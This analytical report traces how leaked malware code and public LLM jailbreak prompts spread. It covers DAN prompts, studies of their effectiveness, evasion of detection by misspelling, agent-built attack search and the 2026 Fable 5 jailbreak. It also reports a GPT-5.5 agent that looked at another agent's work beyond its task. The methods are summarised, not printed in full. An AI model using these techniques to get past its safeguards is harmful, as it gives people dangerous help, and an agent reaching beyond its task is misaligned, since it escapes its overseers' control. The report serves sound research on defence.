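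*The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (Böck, Sundermann and colleagues, 2023) measured two Mirai descendants, Hajime and Mozi, for more than eight months and concluded that the family had become too varied for any single botnet to represent the rest. Censys describes a more recent descendant, Aisuru, whose operators keep finding new flaws in routers and video recorders. US authorities took down many of Aisuru's control servers in March 2026, but within four months the number of reported servers was more than double its level before the takedown. The data come from volunteers' reports, so the growth may partly reflect more reporting. The original Mirai code is still on GitHub, where researchers use it as a reference copy (*LLM-assisted Generation of Pseudo-C2 Servers for IoT Malware Dynamic Analysis*, 2026).

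### Babuk and LockBit

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so the attacker can demand money for the key. According to *From Cyber Threat to Data Shield* (2025), a member of the Babuk ransomware group published its source code on a Russian forum in September 2021, saying he had advanced cancer. The leak included a version for VMware ESXi, software that lets one server run many virtual computers. An attacker who encrypts such a server can disable all its virtual computers at once.

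SentinelLABS's *Hypervisor Ransomware*, published in May 2023 by the research arm of the security firm SentinelOne, traced ten families of ESXi ransomware to Babuk's leaked code. The researchers searched for "Doesn't encrypted files", an ungrammatical status message in Babuk's source that copiers had left unchanged. They then built a clean copy of Babuk and compared each suspected derivative with it, function by function. One sample, from the Play ransomware group, still had the default file name that Babuk's own tools assign.

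Through early 2022, SentinelLABS saw few signs that anyone was using the code, apart from a short-lived "Babuk 2.0" and occasional Windows ransomware. A version from the large criminal group Conti appeared in April 2022. In May, Trend Micro's *New Linux-Based Ransomware Cheerscrypt Targets EXSi Devices* described another, which its users had modified for their own purposes. Most of the derivatives appeared between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023. Defenders were quicker to use the leak, with researchers releasing a free decryption tool about two months after it, according to SecurityWeek's *Leaked Babuk Code Fuels New Wave of VMware ESXi Ransomware*.

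The LockBit software leaked in September 2022 was a builder, a program that turns a user's settings into finished ransomware. The user can choose which folders to skip and whether to delete logs, for example, without having to read or write any code. Cynet reports that someone calling himself Proton offered a copy to the malware archive VX-Underground on 10 September, and that a second copy became public on 21 September. LockBit blamed an unhappy former programmer.

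Outsiders used the builder almost at once. Securelist's *Lockbit leak, research opportunities on tools leaked from TAs* describes an intrusion that Kaspersky investigated "immediately after" the leak. The ransom note came from a previously unknown "National Hazard Agency" and directed the victim to its own contact addresses rather than LockBit's negotiation site. Kaspersky later analysed 396 different LockBit samples and found that most came from the leaked builders, 312 of them according to Security Affairs' *Leaked LockBit 3.0 ransomware builder used by multiple threat actors*.

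These 312 samples are not a count of attacks by outsiders, because LockBit's own partners could also use the leaked builder and one attacker can generate any number of samples. A better sign of outside use is that 77 of the 396 ransom notes never mentioned LockBit, though this count misses outsiders who kept the name. In November 2023 a group known as Spacecolon was posing as LockBit, with a similar website for publishing stolen data, according to Trend Micro's *LockBit Attempts to Stay Afloat With a New Version*. Securelist found that decryption tools based on LockBit's known keys did not work on files encrypted by outsiders, who generate their own keys, so police action against LockBit is of little help to these victims.

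| Leak | First known use by others | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Mirai source code, 30 September 2016 | Mid-October 2016, after about 2 weeks | 33 groups of servers within 5 months, and new variants ever since |
| Babuk source code, September 2021 | By early 2022, after some months | Most known ESXi derivatives after roughly 10 to 20 months |
| LockBit builder, 21 September 2022 | Almost immediately | Most of Kaspersky's 396 samples; Spacecolon active after 14 months |

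Ease of use may explain part of the difference, but Babuk's leak also included build tools. Demand probably mattered more. Mirai and LockBit were already notorious when they leaked, while relatively few criminals were attacking ESXi servers in 2021. Alex Delamotte, a SentinelOne researcher quoted by SC Media, thinks the ESXiArgs campaign in February 2023, 17 months after Babuk's code leaked, showed a wider audience what such attacks could do and drove the increase in Babuk variants. Some of the delay may also be due to researchers noticing the variants late. SentinelLABS points out that researchers concentrate on Windows and can miss what happens on other systems.

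### How researchers trace shared code

Calleja and colleagues collected the source code of 456 malware samples from 1975 to 2016 and searched it for shared passages in two ways. The first used a program called Deckard, which turns code into a diagram of its grammatical structure and looks for matching diagrams. Deckard can match copied code even if variables have been renamed, but it may also match unrelated lists of numbers. It reported 7,655 matches among the 115 samples with C or C++ code, of which the researchers accepted only 984 after checking by hand. The second method compared the text of every pair of files. Only about 6% of its matches were false, but it misses passages with changed names, and it took eight days, compared with 1.4 hours for Deckard.

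Samples that shared code usually dated from one to four years apart. Calleja and colleagues suggest that the same people may have worked on both, or that groups working together had shared code. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found longer gaps in a larger successor study, *MASCOT*. They collected 6,032 Windows samples from GitHub and found functions from a 2009 worm in botnets from 2016 and in a program from 2021. Some samples went undetected by all of the more than seventy antivirus engines tested, even though they had kept the original function names. However, people go to GitHub to find and copy code, so the dataset probably overrepresents old public code compared with what criminals trade privately.

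Li and colleagues also tested whether malware that copies code inherits its flaws. Half of the 20 samples that reused the most code from the worm Mydoom had the same two kinds of programming error, compared with 6% of all C and C++ samples. Defenders can sometimes exploit an inherited flaw. The security firm Calif found a mistake in ransomware made with the leaked LockBit builder that may let victims recover some of their files without paying, although newer variants don't have it.

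Researchers usually have only the finished program. In *MalTree*, Amalan, Smaragdakis and Viering (2026) ran 103,883 malicious programs from 538 families in isolated machines and converted each one's code, behaviour and memory contents into a list of numbers. They then measured how far apart the lists were and joined the closest ones step by step into a family tree, as biologists do with species. To test the tree, they compared the order in which it implied the programs had emerged with the dates VirusTotal first received them. The two agreed in 87% of cases, compared with about half for guessing. The grouping into families is less impressive, because the researchers used antivirus companies' family labels to train the step that produces the final lists.

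### What shared code proves about contact

Two programs can contain the same code even if their developers had no contact. Calleja and colleagues found identical passages in the remote-control malware XtremeRAT and the Linux kernel, all from a free compression library. Some analysts wrongly attributed the ransomware in the ESXiArgs campaign to Babuk because of a similar overlap. SentinelLABS found little in common between the two except a freely available implementation of the same cipher.

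Close similarity is stronger evidence of a link between developers when the code isn't public. *Understanding Crypto-Ransomware* (2023) found that a piece of code in later versions of the ransomware CryptoWall was 97% similar to code in another family, Critroni, and concluded that the two had the same developer or that their developers were partners. Theft or a sale through a middleman could also explain the similarity.

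Shared code is weaker evidence of a connection between two groups once that code has leaked publicly. If two programs shared Babuk's code before it leaked in September 2021, somebody must have passed it on privately. After the leak, the shared code shows only that both developers could download it. Features missing from the leaked code can still connect two groups. SentinelLABS found that a Conti prototype and a sample associated with the REvil group both resembled Babuk, but also shared an almost identical encryption routine that Babuk lacks. SentinelLABS suggests that the groups may have hired the same developer, shared code deliberately, or been affected by a smaller leak. It considers the link to REvil tentative, partly because the sample's similarities to REvil's earlier ESXi ransomware, from June 2021, are mostly superficial.

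### Newcomers or saved labour

Criminals already had botnets and ransomware before these leaks. The day after Mirai's code was released, Krebs on Security (2016) reported an estimate that a rival botnet, Bashlight, controlled nearly a million devices, many of them the same kinds that Mirai infected. A leak's effect therefore depends on whether it enabled people who could not otherwise have mounted such attacks, or saved work for people who could.

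Most of the users whose history is known were already involved in cybercrime. Daniel Kaye, who wrote the Mirai variant that disrupted Deutsche Telekom's routers, had previously sold his hacking services on dark-web markets. Bursztein recounts that Kaye later admitted a Liberian internet provider had paid him $10,000 to attack its competitors. Conti was one of the best-equipped cybercrime groups, a large organisation with middle managers and a human resources department. Its leaked chats from early 2021 show that it had trouble getting its own ESXi ransomware to work. The version that appeared seven months after the Babuk leak closely resembles Babuk in places, so Conti may have used the leaked code to solve the problem.

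Babuk's code also let existing groups do things they had not done before. Ransom House, which emerged in 2021, at first said that it only stole data and did not encrypt it, but it later adopted ransomware derived from Babuk. Play used the code to produce the first known version of its ransomware for Linux-type systems. SentinelLABS argues that many ransomware groups are skilled with Windows but lack people who can write for Linux. The leak gave these groups Linux code that they might not have found anyone to write.

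LockBit's builder is the best evidence that leaked code brings in newcomers. Kaspersky says that using it doesn't require advanced programming skills, and Trend Micro says that the leak made it easier to start a ransomware business. Many of Kaspersky's samples had the default settings with few or no changes, which is consistent with use by beginners. But Kaspersky suggests that the attackers may have been lazy or in a hurry, which could also be true of experienced criminals. The case of the unknown "National Hazard Agency" is also ambiguous, because its methods of exploring the victim's network and spreading through it resembled those of the main established ransomware groups. A builder doesn't help with those tasks, so the intruders had probably done this before, possibly under another name.

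Mirai offers the best estimate of a leak's effect, because Antonakakis and colleagues were already counting infected devices before the release. For the first eight weeks, the release brought more operators and new kinds of victims, but the number of infected devices didn't rise above its September level. The number briefly doubled in late November, which required a router exploit that wasn't in the published code. Still, the exploit spread through a variant of Mirai, and without the release the variant's author would have had to get a botnet program elsewhere or write one.

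## Jailbreak prompts shared in public since 2022

Using the leaked source code of Mirai or Babuk takes some programming, whereas anyone with a chat window can try a jailbreak prompt and change a few words if it doesn't work. Hobbyists have done this in public since the month after ChatGPT's release, and researchers have followed many of their prompts from site to site.

### "Do Anything Now"

The best-known prompts are the "Do Anything Now" or DAN prompts, which Reddit users began posting in December 2022. A DAN prompt tells ChatGPT to play a character who doesn't have to follow OpenAI's rules, and repeats the instruction several times. Users copied the text, asked the character something ChatGPT would normally refuse, and reported whether it answered. When a prompt stopped working, somebody posted a new version, often with a version number. One widely copied version added a game in which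 the model lost points for every refusal. Others told ChatGPT that it was running in a developer mode.

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) dates its earliest basic DAN prompt to 8 January 2023. By 9 February, variants had reached other parts of Reddit and the chat service Discord. The researchers found fewer than ten jailbreak prompts of any kind from December 2022, so they probably missed DAN's first few weeks. A more elaborate family of prompts, first seen on 8 February, averaged more than twice the length of the basic one. Jailbreak prompts were longest in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released updated models. This suggests that users were adding material to get around the updates, though longer prompts were not reliably more successful.

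Many of the changes users made to shared jailbreak prompts made little difference. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, altered highly effective prompts one part at a time. Renaming the character the model was told to play had almost no effect, and many DAN variants differed only in that name. Removing the description of the character's bad morals, or the instruction never to refuse, cut the success rate by almost half. A long series of DAN versions is therefore weak evidence that users were finding new techniques.

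### The first year of shared prompts

Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023. Their 14 sources were three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites for sharing prompts and two public datasets. Users of these platforms had marked 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks.

To group related jailbreaks, the researchers counted how many single-character edits it would take to turn each prompt into each of the others. They linked two prompts if the resulting similarity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was above 0.5. An algorithm then looked for clusters with many links inside them and few to the outside. This produced 131 groups of prompts, which the paper calls communities. The method measures the spread of texts better than the spread of ideas, because it catches copies with small changes but would miss a new prompt based on the idea behind DAN but written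 from scratch.

About nine in ten groups had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small groups appeared in two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The 11 largest groups averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that users pass on the prompts that work and the others soon disappear. Their own tests support this only modestly. GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, answered 68.5% of the time when given prompts from the large groups and 64.4% of the time when given a sample from the smaller groups. A group's lifetime is also the time between its first and last prompt, so groups with more prompts will tend to last longer regardless of how well the prompts work.

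Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 79% did so only once. Twenty-eight accounts kept revising and posting prompts for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most active account shared 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days and quickly adapted prompts written for GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

Groups of prompts usually started on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. One group, which the researchers named "Anarchy", started on Discord and took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit, apparently because users had asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, where they might be detected. These figures measure spread between platforms, not between types of actor, and much of the sharing was probably among hobbyists.

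Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied between 62% and 100% of each month's jailbreak prompts. From September, websites supplied more than 75%, and the largest of these was FlowGPT. Users had begun to publish jailbreaks on such sites packaged with a model, so visitors no longer had to copy the text into a chatbot.

### How long the prompts kept working

To measure the prompts' effectiveness, Shen and colleagues took five from each of the 11 largest groups and combined them with 390 questions in 13 categories that OpenAI's policies restricted. They repeated the test on three dated versions of GPT-3.5:

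| Version | Answered without a jailbreak | With the average jailbreak | With the most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The rates without a jailbreak are high because the model readily answered some of the restricted questions, such as those about political lobbying. The March version answered 5% of questions about illegal activity when asked directly, 52% with the average jailbreak and all of them with the best one. Five prompts worked at least 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days.

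By November, OpenAI had evidently added a defense that recognized jailbreak prompts. Adding one to a question now made the model less likely to answer than asking directly, and with some of the old prompts it even refused to work out one plus one. But users could easily evade the defense without knowing how it worked. When the researchers misspelled 10% of the words at random, the success rate of the most effective prompts rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. Finding an altered version that worked better than the original took fewer than ten attempts on average.

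Nobody outside OpenAI knows when it learned of these prompts, so how long it took to respond with a fix is uncertain. Basic DAN prompts had been public for at least five months when the June version came out, but that version was hardly more resistant than the March one.

### Whether beginners can write their own

If beginners can easily invent a working jailbreak, it matters less how fast existing ones spread. Yu and colleagues tested this with 92 people, half of whom rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or less out of 10. Each person tried to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. They had unlimited attempts but saw no example jailbreaks beforehand.

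Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking directly for the story, and the model refused every time. Many novices then found an approach that worked, though some never did. The self-described experts more often got detailed answers and succeeded in several ways. Most of the experts imitated existing jailbreaks, and some reused names such as DAN. The novices' approaches were more varied. Some claimed that the answer would protect someone from harm, a pretext that the researchers had not found among 448 jailbreaks from the internet. Everyone who tried this pretext got at least one detailed answer.

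These results are good evidence that people reinvent jailbreaks independently, at least those that rely on simple pretexts. However, all the participants had used ChatGPT before, and they may have read about jailbreaks. They also needed only one fairly mild answer from a model weakly protected by today's standards.

Half the participants could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts. They did not do significantly better than the others, perhaps because many participants succeeded without it. But when Yu and colleagues built an automatic system that had one model repeatedly rewrite a prompt and another rate the results, it turned 729 of 766 failed prompts into successful ones.

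### Where people share jailbreaks now

The forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak, one of the three that Shen and colleagues studied, had 13,500 members in 2023. It had more than 229,000 when Reddit banned it without warning on 18 December 2025 (PiunikaWeb, 2025). WIRED's *Google's and OpenAI's Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* describes users of the forum asking for sexualised fake pictures of a real woman, and reports that Reddit banned it for violating a rule against breaking the site. Around the same time, X changed its terms to forbid jailbreaking from 15 January 2026, and GitHub was taking down collections of prompts.

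Many of the displaced users went to Discord, where jailbreakers already had communities. A jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator had started one in May 2023 to pool members' methods, according to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*. Two days after the ban, somebody also registered a web address for a replacement forum, according to records from the site-checking service URLert. The forum runs on Lemmy, free software for Reddit-like sites that anyone can host. The registration record doesn't show how many members moved there.

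The ban may have made jailbreaks harder for casual users to find. It probably also made them harder for AI companies to find, judging by the "Anarchy" group's slow spread from Discord. A large public forum makes it easy for companies to collect the prompts they need to block.

Discord was already important before the ban. Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues collected 198 jailbreaks and similar attacks from online communities between January and May 2025 for *PrompTrend* (2025), and 42.9% of them first appeared on Discord. The monitoring company Open Measures has since reported that people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord, and sell them on Telegram (IT Brew, *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*). Posts on X often point users to Discord, though the researcher behind the report calls his view of X's role more a subjective interpretation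 than a finding from data.

Between July 2025 and July 2026, the security firm Bitsight found jailbreaks on forums, GitHub and Telegram, and in private messages. Stevens reports in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* that users are moving from single prompts to repeatable procedures, which may include disguising a request, trying it on several models, and sending it again after a refusal. Old prompts are still available, and one post on the crime forum DarkForums has offered a free ChatGPT jailbreak since 2023. Criminals can therefore get hobbyist-style prompts for free, but Hughes and colleagues found that sellers often give away methods that have stopped working.

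The amount of this activity is hard to estimate. BI.ZONE's *Threat Zone 2026* (2026) is based on more than 7,400 posts about AI models and tools from underground forums and Telegram channels, but jailbreaking is only one of the topics. Discussion of jailbreaks can begin almost as soon as a model is released. ZeroFox's *Flash Report* covers dark-web discussion of alleged jailbreaks for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, including a forum post from 10 June 2026, the day after the model's release. Posts like this are better evidence that people want jailbreaks than that the jailbreaks work.

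### Whether posted prompts still work

Most publicly posted jailbreak prompts now seem to fail on leading commercial models. Gasmi and colleagues tested their 198 techniques on nine such models and got success rates of only about 1 to 4%, while Shen and colleagues found an average of 68.5% on the early GPT-3.5. The two studies used different questions and scoring, so the exact gap means little, but it is probably too large for those differences to explain fully.

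*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that users' jailbreak attempts were not much more complex than ordinary conversations and were not getting more complex over time. The paper's interpretation is that safeguards are improving while users are stuck at a certain level of complexity. Alternatively, simple attempts may still have been succeeding often enough that users didn't bother with anything harder. The low success rates in Gasmi and colleagues' tests favor the first explanation, at least for leading models.

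*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute had found jailbreaks for every frontier model it tested. Within six months, however, the time experts needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models. Getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for some other harmful content. More capable models were not much harder to jailbreak, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies credits the improvement to developers' work on safeguards.

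Better safeguards make jailbreaks rarer, but they also make each one more worth sharing or selling, because copying it saves more work. Copying a jailbreak that anyone can find in ten minutes saves very little. If finding it takes an expert seven hours, copying it saves most of a working day and gives beginners a jailbreak they might never have found.

A jailbreak can still be a fixed text. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) compiles 28 jailbreaks for use on frontier models, all of them templates that can hold any request. Nineteen hide the request and the answer in a cipher. Most of the 28 came from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards for Anthropic's reward program or for the British and American government AI institutes, and some came from published papers. The low success of publicly posted prompts may therefore have less to do with their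 fixed wording than with their being public, which lets developers collect them and train against them.

### Why one jailbreak works on several models

Shen and colleagues also tried their prompts, most of which people had written for ChatGPT, on five other models:

| Model | Answered without a jailbreak | With the average jailbreak | With the most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
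| PaLM 2 (Google) | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM (Zhipu AI) | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Vicuna (LMSYS) | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |
| Dolly (Databricks) | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |

The most effective prompts worked on every model, but the average prompt barely helped on PaLM 2. (Dolly had so little safety training that it answered most questions anyway.)

Developers train their models on much of the same public text and teach them to refuse in similar ways, so the models probably share some weaknesses. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) examined this in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, using 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, for a total of 10,329 inputs, and had each model answer each input ten times. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help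 it gave. The researchers measured a jailbreak's strength on a model by averaging the ten scores. They counted the jailbreak as a success on another model if at least one of that model's ten answers scored 0.5 or higher.

The researchers then measured how similarly the models process harmless text. A model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, and prompts it treats as alike get similar lists. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, the researchers found the 100 nearest neighbors in each model. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbors they share, divided by the number that appear in either model's set. If two models share 60 of 100 neighbors for every prompt, their sets contain 140 different neighbors per prompt, so the similarity is 60/140, or about 0.43.

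The stronger a jailbreak was on one model, the more likely it was to work on another, and strength was generally a better predictor when the models were similar. Strong jailbreaks sometimes transferred between dissimilar models, but of the 380 model pairs, no highly similar pair had poor transfer. The relationship was clearest for models with at least 14 billion parameters.

Angell and colleagues tested whether similarity causes transfer by using distillation to make models more alike. In three experiments, they trained one model (the student) on the answers that a model from another family (the teacher) gave to 52,000 harmless requests. The two became more similar, and jailbreaks that worked on the student then worked better on the teacher, even though the student wasn't trained on the teacher's answers to harmful requests. Someone who copies a hosted model in this way can use the copy to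 develop jailbreaks in private. However, the experiments covered only open-weight models, so they don't show how well this would work against a leading commercial model with separate filters.

Gasmi and colleagues found only limited transfer between the nine commercial models they tested. This may still be consistent with the other results, because most of their techniques were weak even on the model where they worked best, and Angell and colleagues' results suggest that weak jailbreaks rarely transfer.

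### Attacks built by AI agents

A program can also search for a jailbreak. A common method adds a short string to a request and changes it piece by piece, using the model's parameters to estimate which changes will make a desired reply more likely. Researchers measure progress by a number called the loss, which approaches zero as the model becomes certain to give that reply. Researchers have published the original method, GCG, and more than 30 methods derived from it.

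In *Claudini* (2026), researchers had AI agents, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, try to improve the programs that search for jailbreaks, rather than write jailbreaks themselves. The agents started with the code of 33 published search methods and a record of how well each had performed. They then repeatedly read the earlier results, wrote a new variant, tested it within a fixed computing budget, and used the outcome to decide what to try next.

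In one experiment, the agents attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that checks messages for unsafe content. The agents developed their methods on a single harmful request, and the researchers then tested those methods on 40 other requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best published method got 48% of the 40 requests past the filter, while the agents' best methods from two separate runs got 75% and 80% past it.

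In another experiment, the agents practised making three older models produce random text. The researchers then used the resulting methods for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model specially trained to resist it, which the agents had never attacked. The agents' best method succeeded in all 50 tests, compared with 82% for the best published method, even after the researchers had tuned its settings with conventional software.

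Most of the improvement came from combining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings. To see how much the agents depended on earlier work, the researchers started some of them with only GCG. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 2.12 with only GCG, compared with 0.12 with the full library. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.03, compared with 1.06. Without the library, both did worse than the tuning software, which reached 1.70 with the best published method.

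This is some of the most direct evidence that earlier published work speeds up attackers, but it doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had published the methods. The agents lost a ready-made collection of working code with test results, but they could still use the internet, although they weren't told to look for earlier methods. Claude Opus 4.6 found one and used it, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG. The experiment therefore suggests that such a collection can help a lot even when much of the underlying research is freely available, just as LockBit's builder helped people who could in principle have written their own ransomware.

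The experiments also suggest that an outsider who sees only the finished methods may have trouble telling copying from independent reinvention. Claude Opus 4.6 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 separately arrived at the same main idea, probably in part because they had started from the same library. In another run, the GPT-5.5 agent noticed that a Claude agent was using the same computers, looked at the Claude agent's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped that run and restarted it from an earlier point.

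*Claudini* publishes all of its new methods and argues that the risk of misuse is limited, because an attacker needs access to the target model's parameters. This rules out direct use against hosted models such as ChatGPT. An attacker could still run the methods on an open-weight model and hope that the results also work on a hosted one. *Claudini* does not test this, but Angell and colleagues' distillation experiments suggest that it would be more likely to work if the open-weight model had first been trained to imitate the hosted one.

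## The Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026

Until the summer of 2026, developers largely decided for themselves how to respond to a jailbreak. That June, the US government restricted Fable 5, a commercial model, because of a jailbreak three days after the model's release. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model.

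Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public, so it relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. When they block a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anyone who got fully past these safeguards would have Mythos 5's hacking abilities.

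| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from release |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 0 |
| By 11 June | Pliny the Liberator claims to have jailbroken Fable 5 | 2 |
| 12 June | The US government issues its order, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone | 3 |
| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again | 17 |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls | 21 |
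| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier | 22 |
| 24 July | Pliny announces a universal jailbreak but withholds it | 45 |

### Pliny's claim and Amazon's report

Pliny, the jailbreaker who had started a Discord community in 2023, claimed to have used several AI agents together to get answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny posted screenshots and a supposed copy of Fable 5's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.

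Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this wasn't a real jailbreak. It said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, but hadn't disabled the separate classifiers. The company also said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general, publicly available information. Opus 4.8 may have written some of the answers, since it takes over when a classifier blocks a request. The disagreement was partly about what counts as a jailbreak. The term usually covers getting a model past its trained refusals, even if the answer is harmless, but Anthropic was using it only for bypasses that give real help with something very dangerous.

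Researchers at Amazon, which offers Claude through its cloud service, found a different bypass. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities this way, and in one case also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

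Some accounts confuse Pliny's viral post with Amazon's report. 0DIN, an organisation that catalogues jailbreaks, blamed the post for the government's order in *one jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*. Amazon's report is the better-supported explanation, because Anthropic spent the following two weeks reviewing it with Amazon and the government. According to CNAS, researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model, but CNAS doesn't say whether they used the same method.

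### How dangerous the bypass was

The order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. ITWeb Brainstorm's *Fix this code* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, and that the concern was use by military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China. The administration said the jailbreak had come from a "highly credible trusted partner". According to CNAS, the government acted after Anthropic failed to fix the problem immediately and disable access.

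Anthropic replied on the day of the order that the technique was narrow and that the flaws it had revealed were minor, relatively simple and already known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. By the end of June, Anthropic had also tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all eight could reproduce the exploit demonstration. The company objected to recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding, arguing that the same standard applied to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier model releases.

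The tests are good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique itself. If Haiku 4.5 could find the flaws, they were too easy to show whether the same request, applied to harder code, would have drawn out abilities that only a Mythos-class model has. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities. The government's phrase about a trusted partner concerns the reliability of the source and doesn't settle the question.

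Anthropic's description of the case as "routine defensive cybersecurity work" is also hard to reconcile with the list it published in July of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, which included exploit development. So at least one of the answers in Amazon's report was apparently something the safeguards were meant to block, even though much weaker models could have written it.

Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Willison (2026), objected to calling this a bypass. Defenders ask for this kind of help every day, and she argued that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests. A developer couldn't remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking the repairs. But an attacker can send the same request about somebody else's code and keep the list of flaws. The security writer Bruce Schneier took a harsher view of the safeguards in *Anthropic’s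 Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier, 2026), noting that Fable 5 was supposed to be the safe version of Mythos and that people had got around its restriction within days. He and Moussouris could both be right, since a restriction can fail without an attacker gaining much.

Other commentators were more concerned with the order than with the jailbreak. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), called the decision "cartoonish" coming from a government willing to sell advanced AI chips to China. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a munition. Ben Hayum, who wrote the CNAS analysis, considered the jailbreak's severity unresolved and blamed the lack of any standing process for assessing jailbreak reports.

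### The fix and the fix lag

Anthropic designs its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this buffer a safety margin. A user who gets slightly past the classifiers is therefore likely to reach only harmless material. Anthropic had made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it judged that Amazon's technique stayed within it.

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in the report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. Testers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

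Anthropic had reviewed Amazon's report by 12 June, and the new classifier went into public use on 1 July, so the fix came at least 19 days after Anthropic learned of the technique. If Anthropic learned of it on release day, the gap was 22 days.

In this case the fix lag is a poor measure of how long attackers had. Fable 5 was offline for almost all of it, so the public could use the technique on the model for only about three days, from the release to the evening of 12 June. The makers of phones and operating systems can rarely take a product offline like this. Many iPhones were still open to DarkSword a month after Apple finished its patches. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off for everyone within hours and later give all users the fix at once, but its customers lost the model for nearly three weeks.

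The 99% figure applies to one technique. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and repeated ones may attract attention because Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to look for jailbreaks. A larger uncertainty is how well the classifier recognises the same idea in different words.

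Other jailbreaks may also still work, because a classifier aimed at Amazon's technique would not necessarily stop them. 0DIN found that at least 11 jailbreaks from its catalogue worked on Fable 5, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The decline suggests that Anthropic's safeguards had improved a great deal, although the suspension cut 0DIN's testing of Fable 5 short and the full count could be higher.

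A fix may not last, either. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) describes a researcher who had reported two Claude jailbreaks, both of which Anthropic marked as resolved. He says that when he retried one of them, which he calls Inception, shortly before the company's stock market listing in November, it worked again with the same prompts. This is one researcher's account, and Inception is unrelated to Amazon's technique, but it shows why measurements of fix lag should ideally include a later retest.

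The fix also left the same ability available in other models. The new classifier passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration. This doesn't matter much if Anthropic was right that the answers were harmless, but if the government was right to worry about them, a determined user could try to get them from another model.

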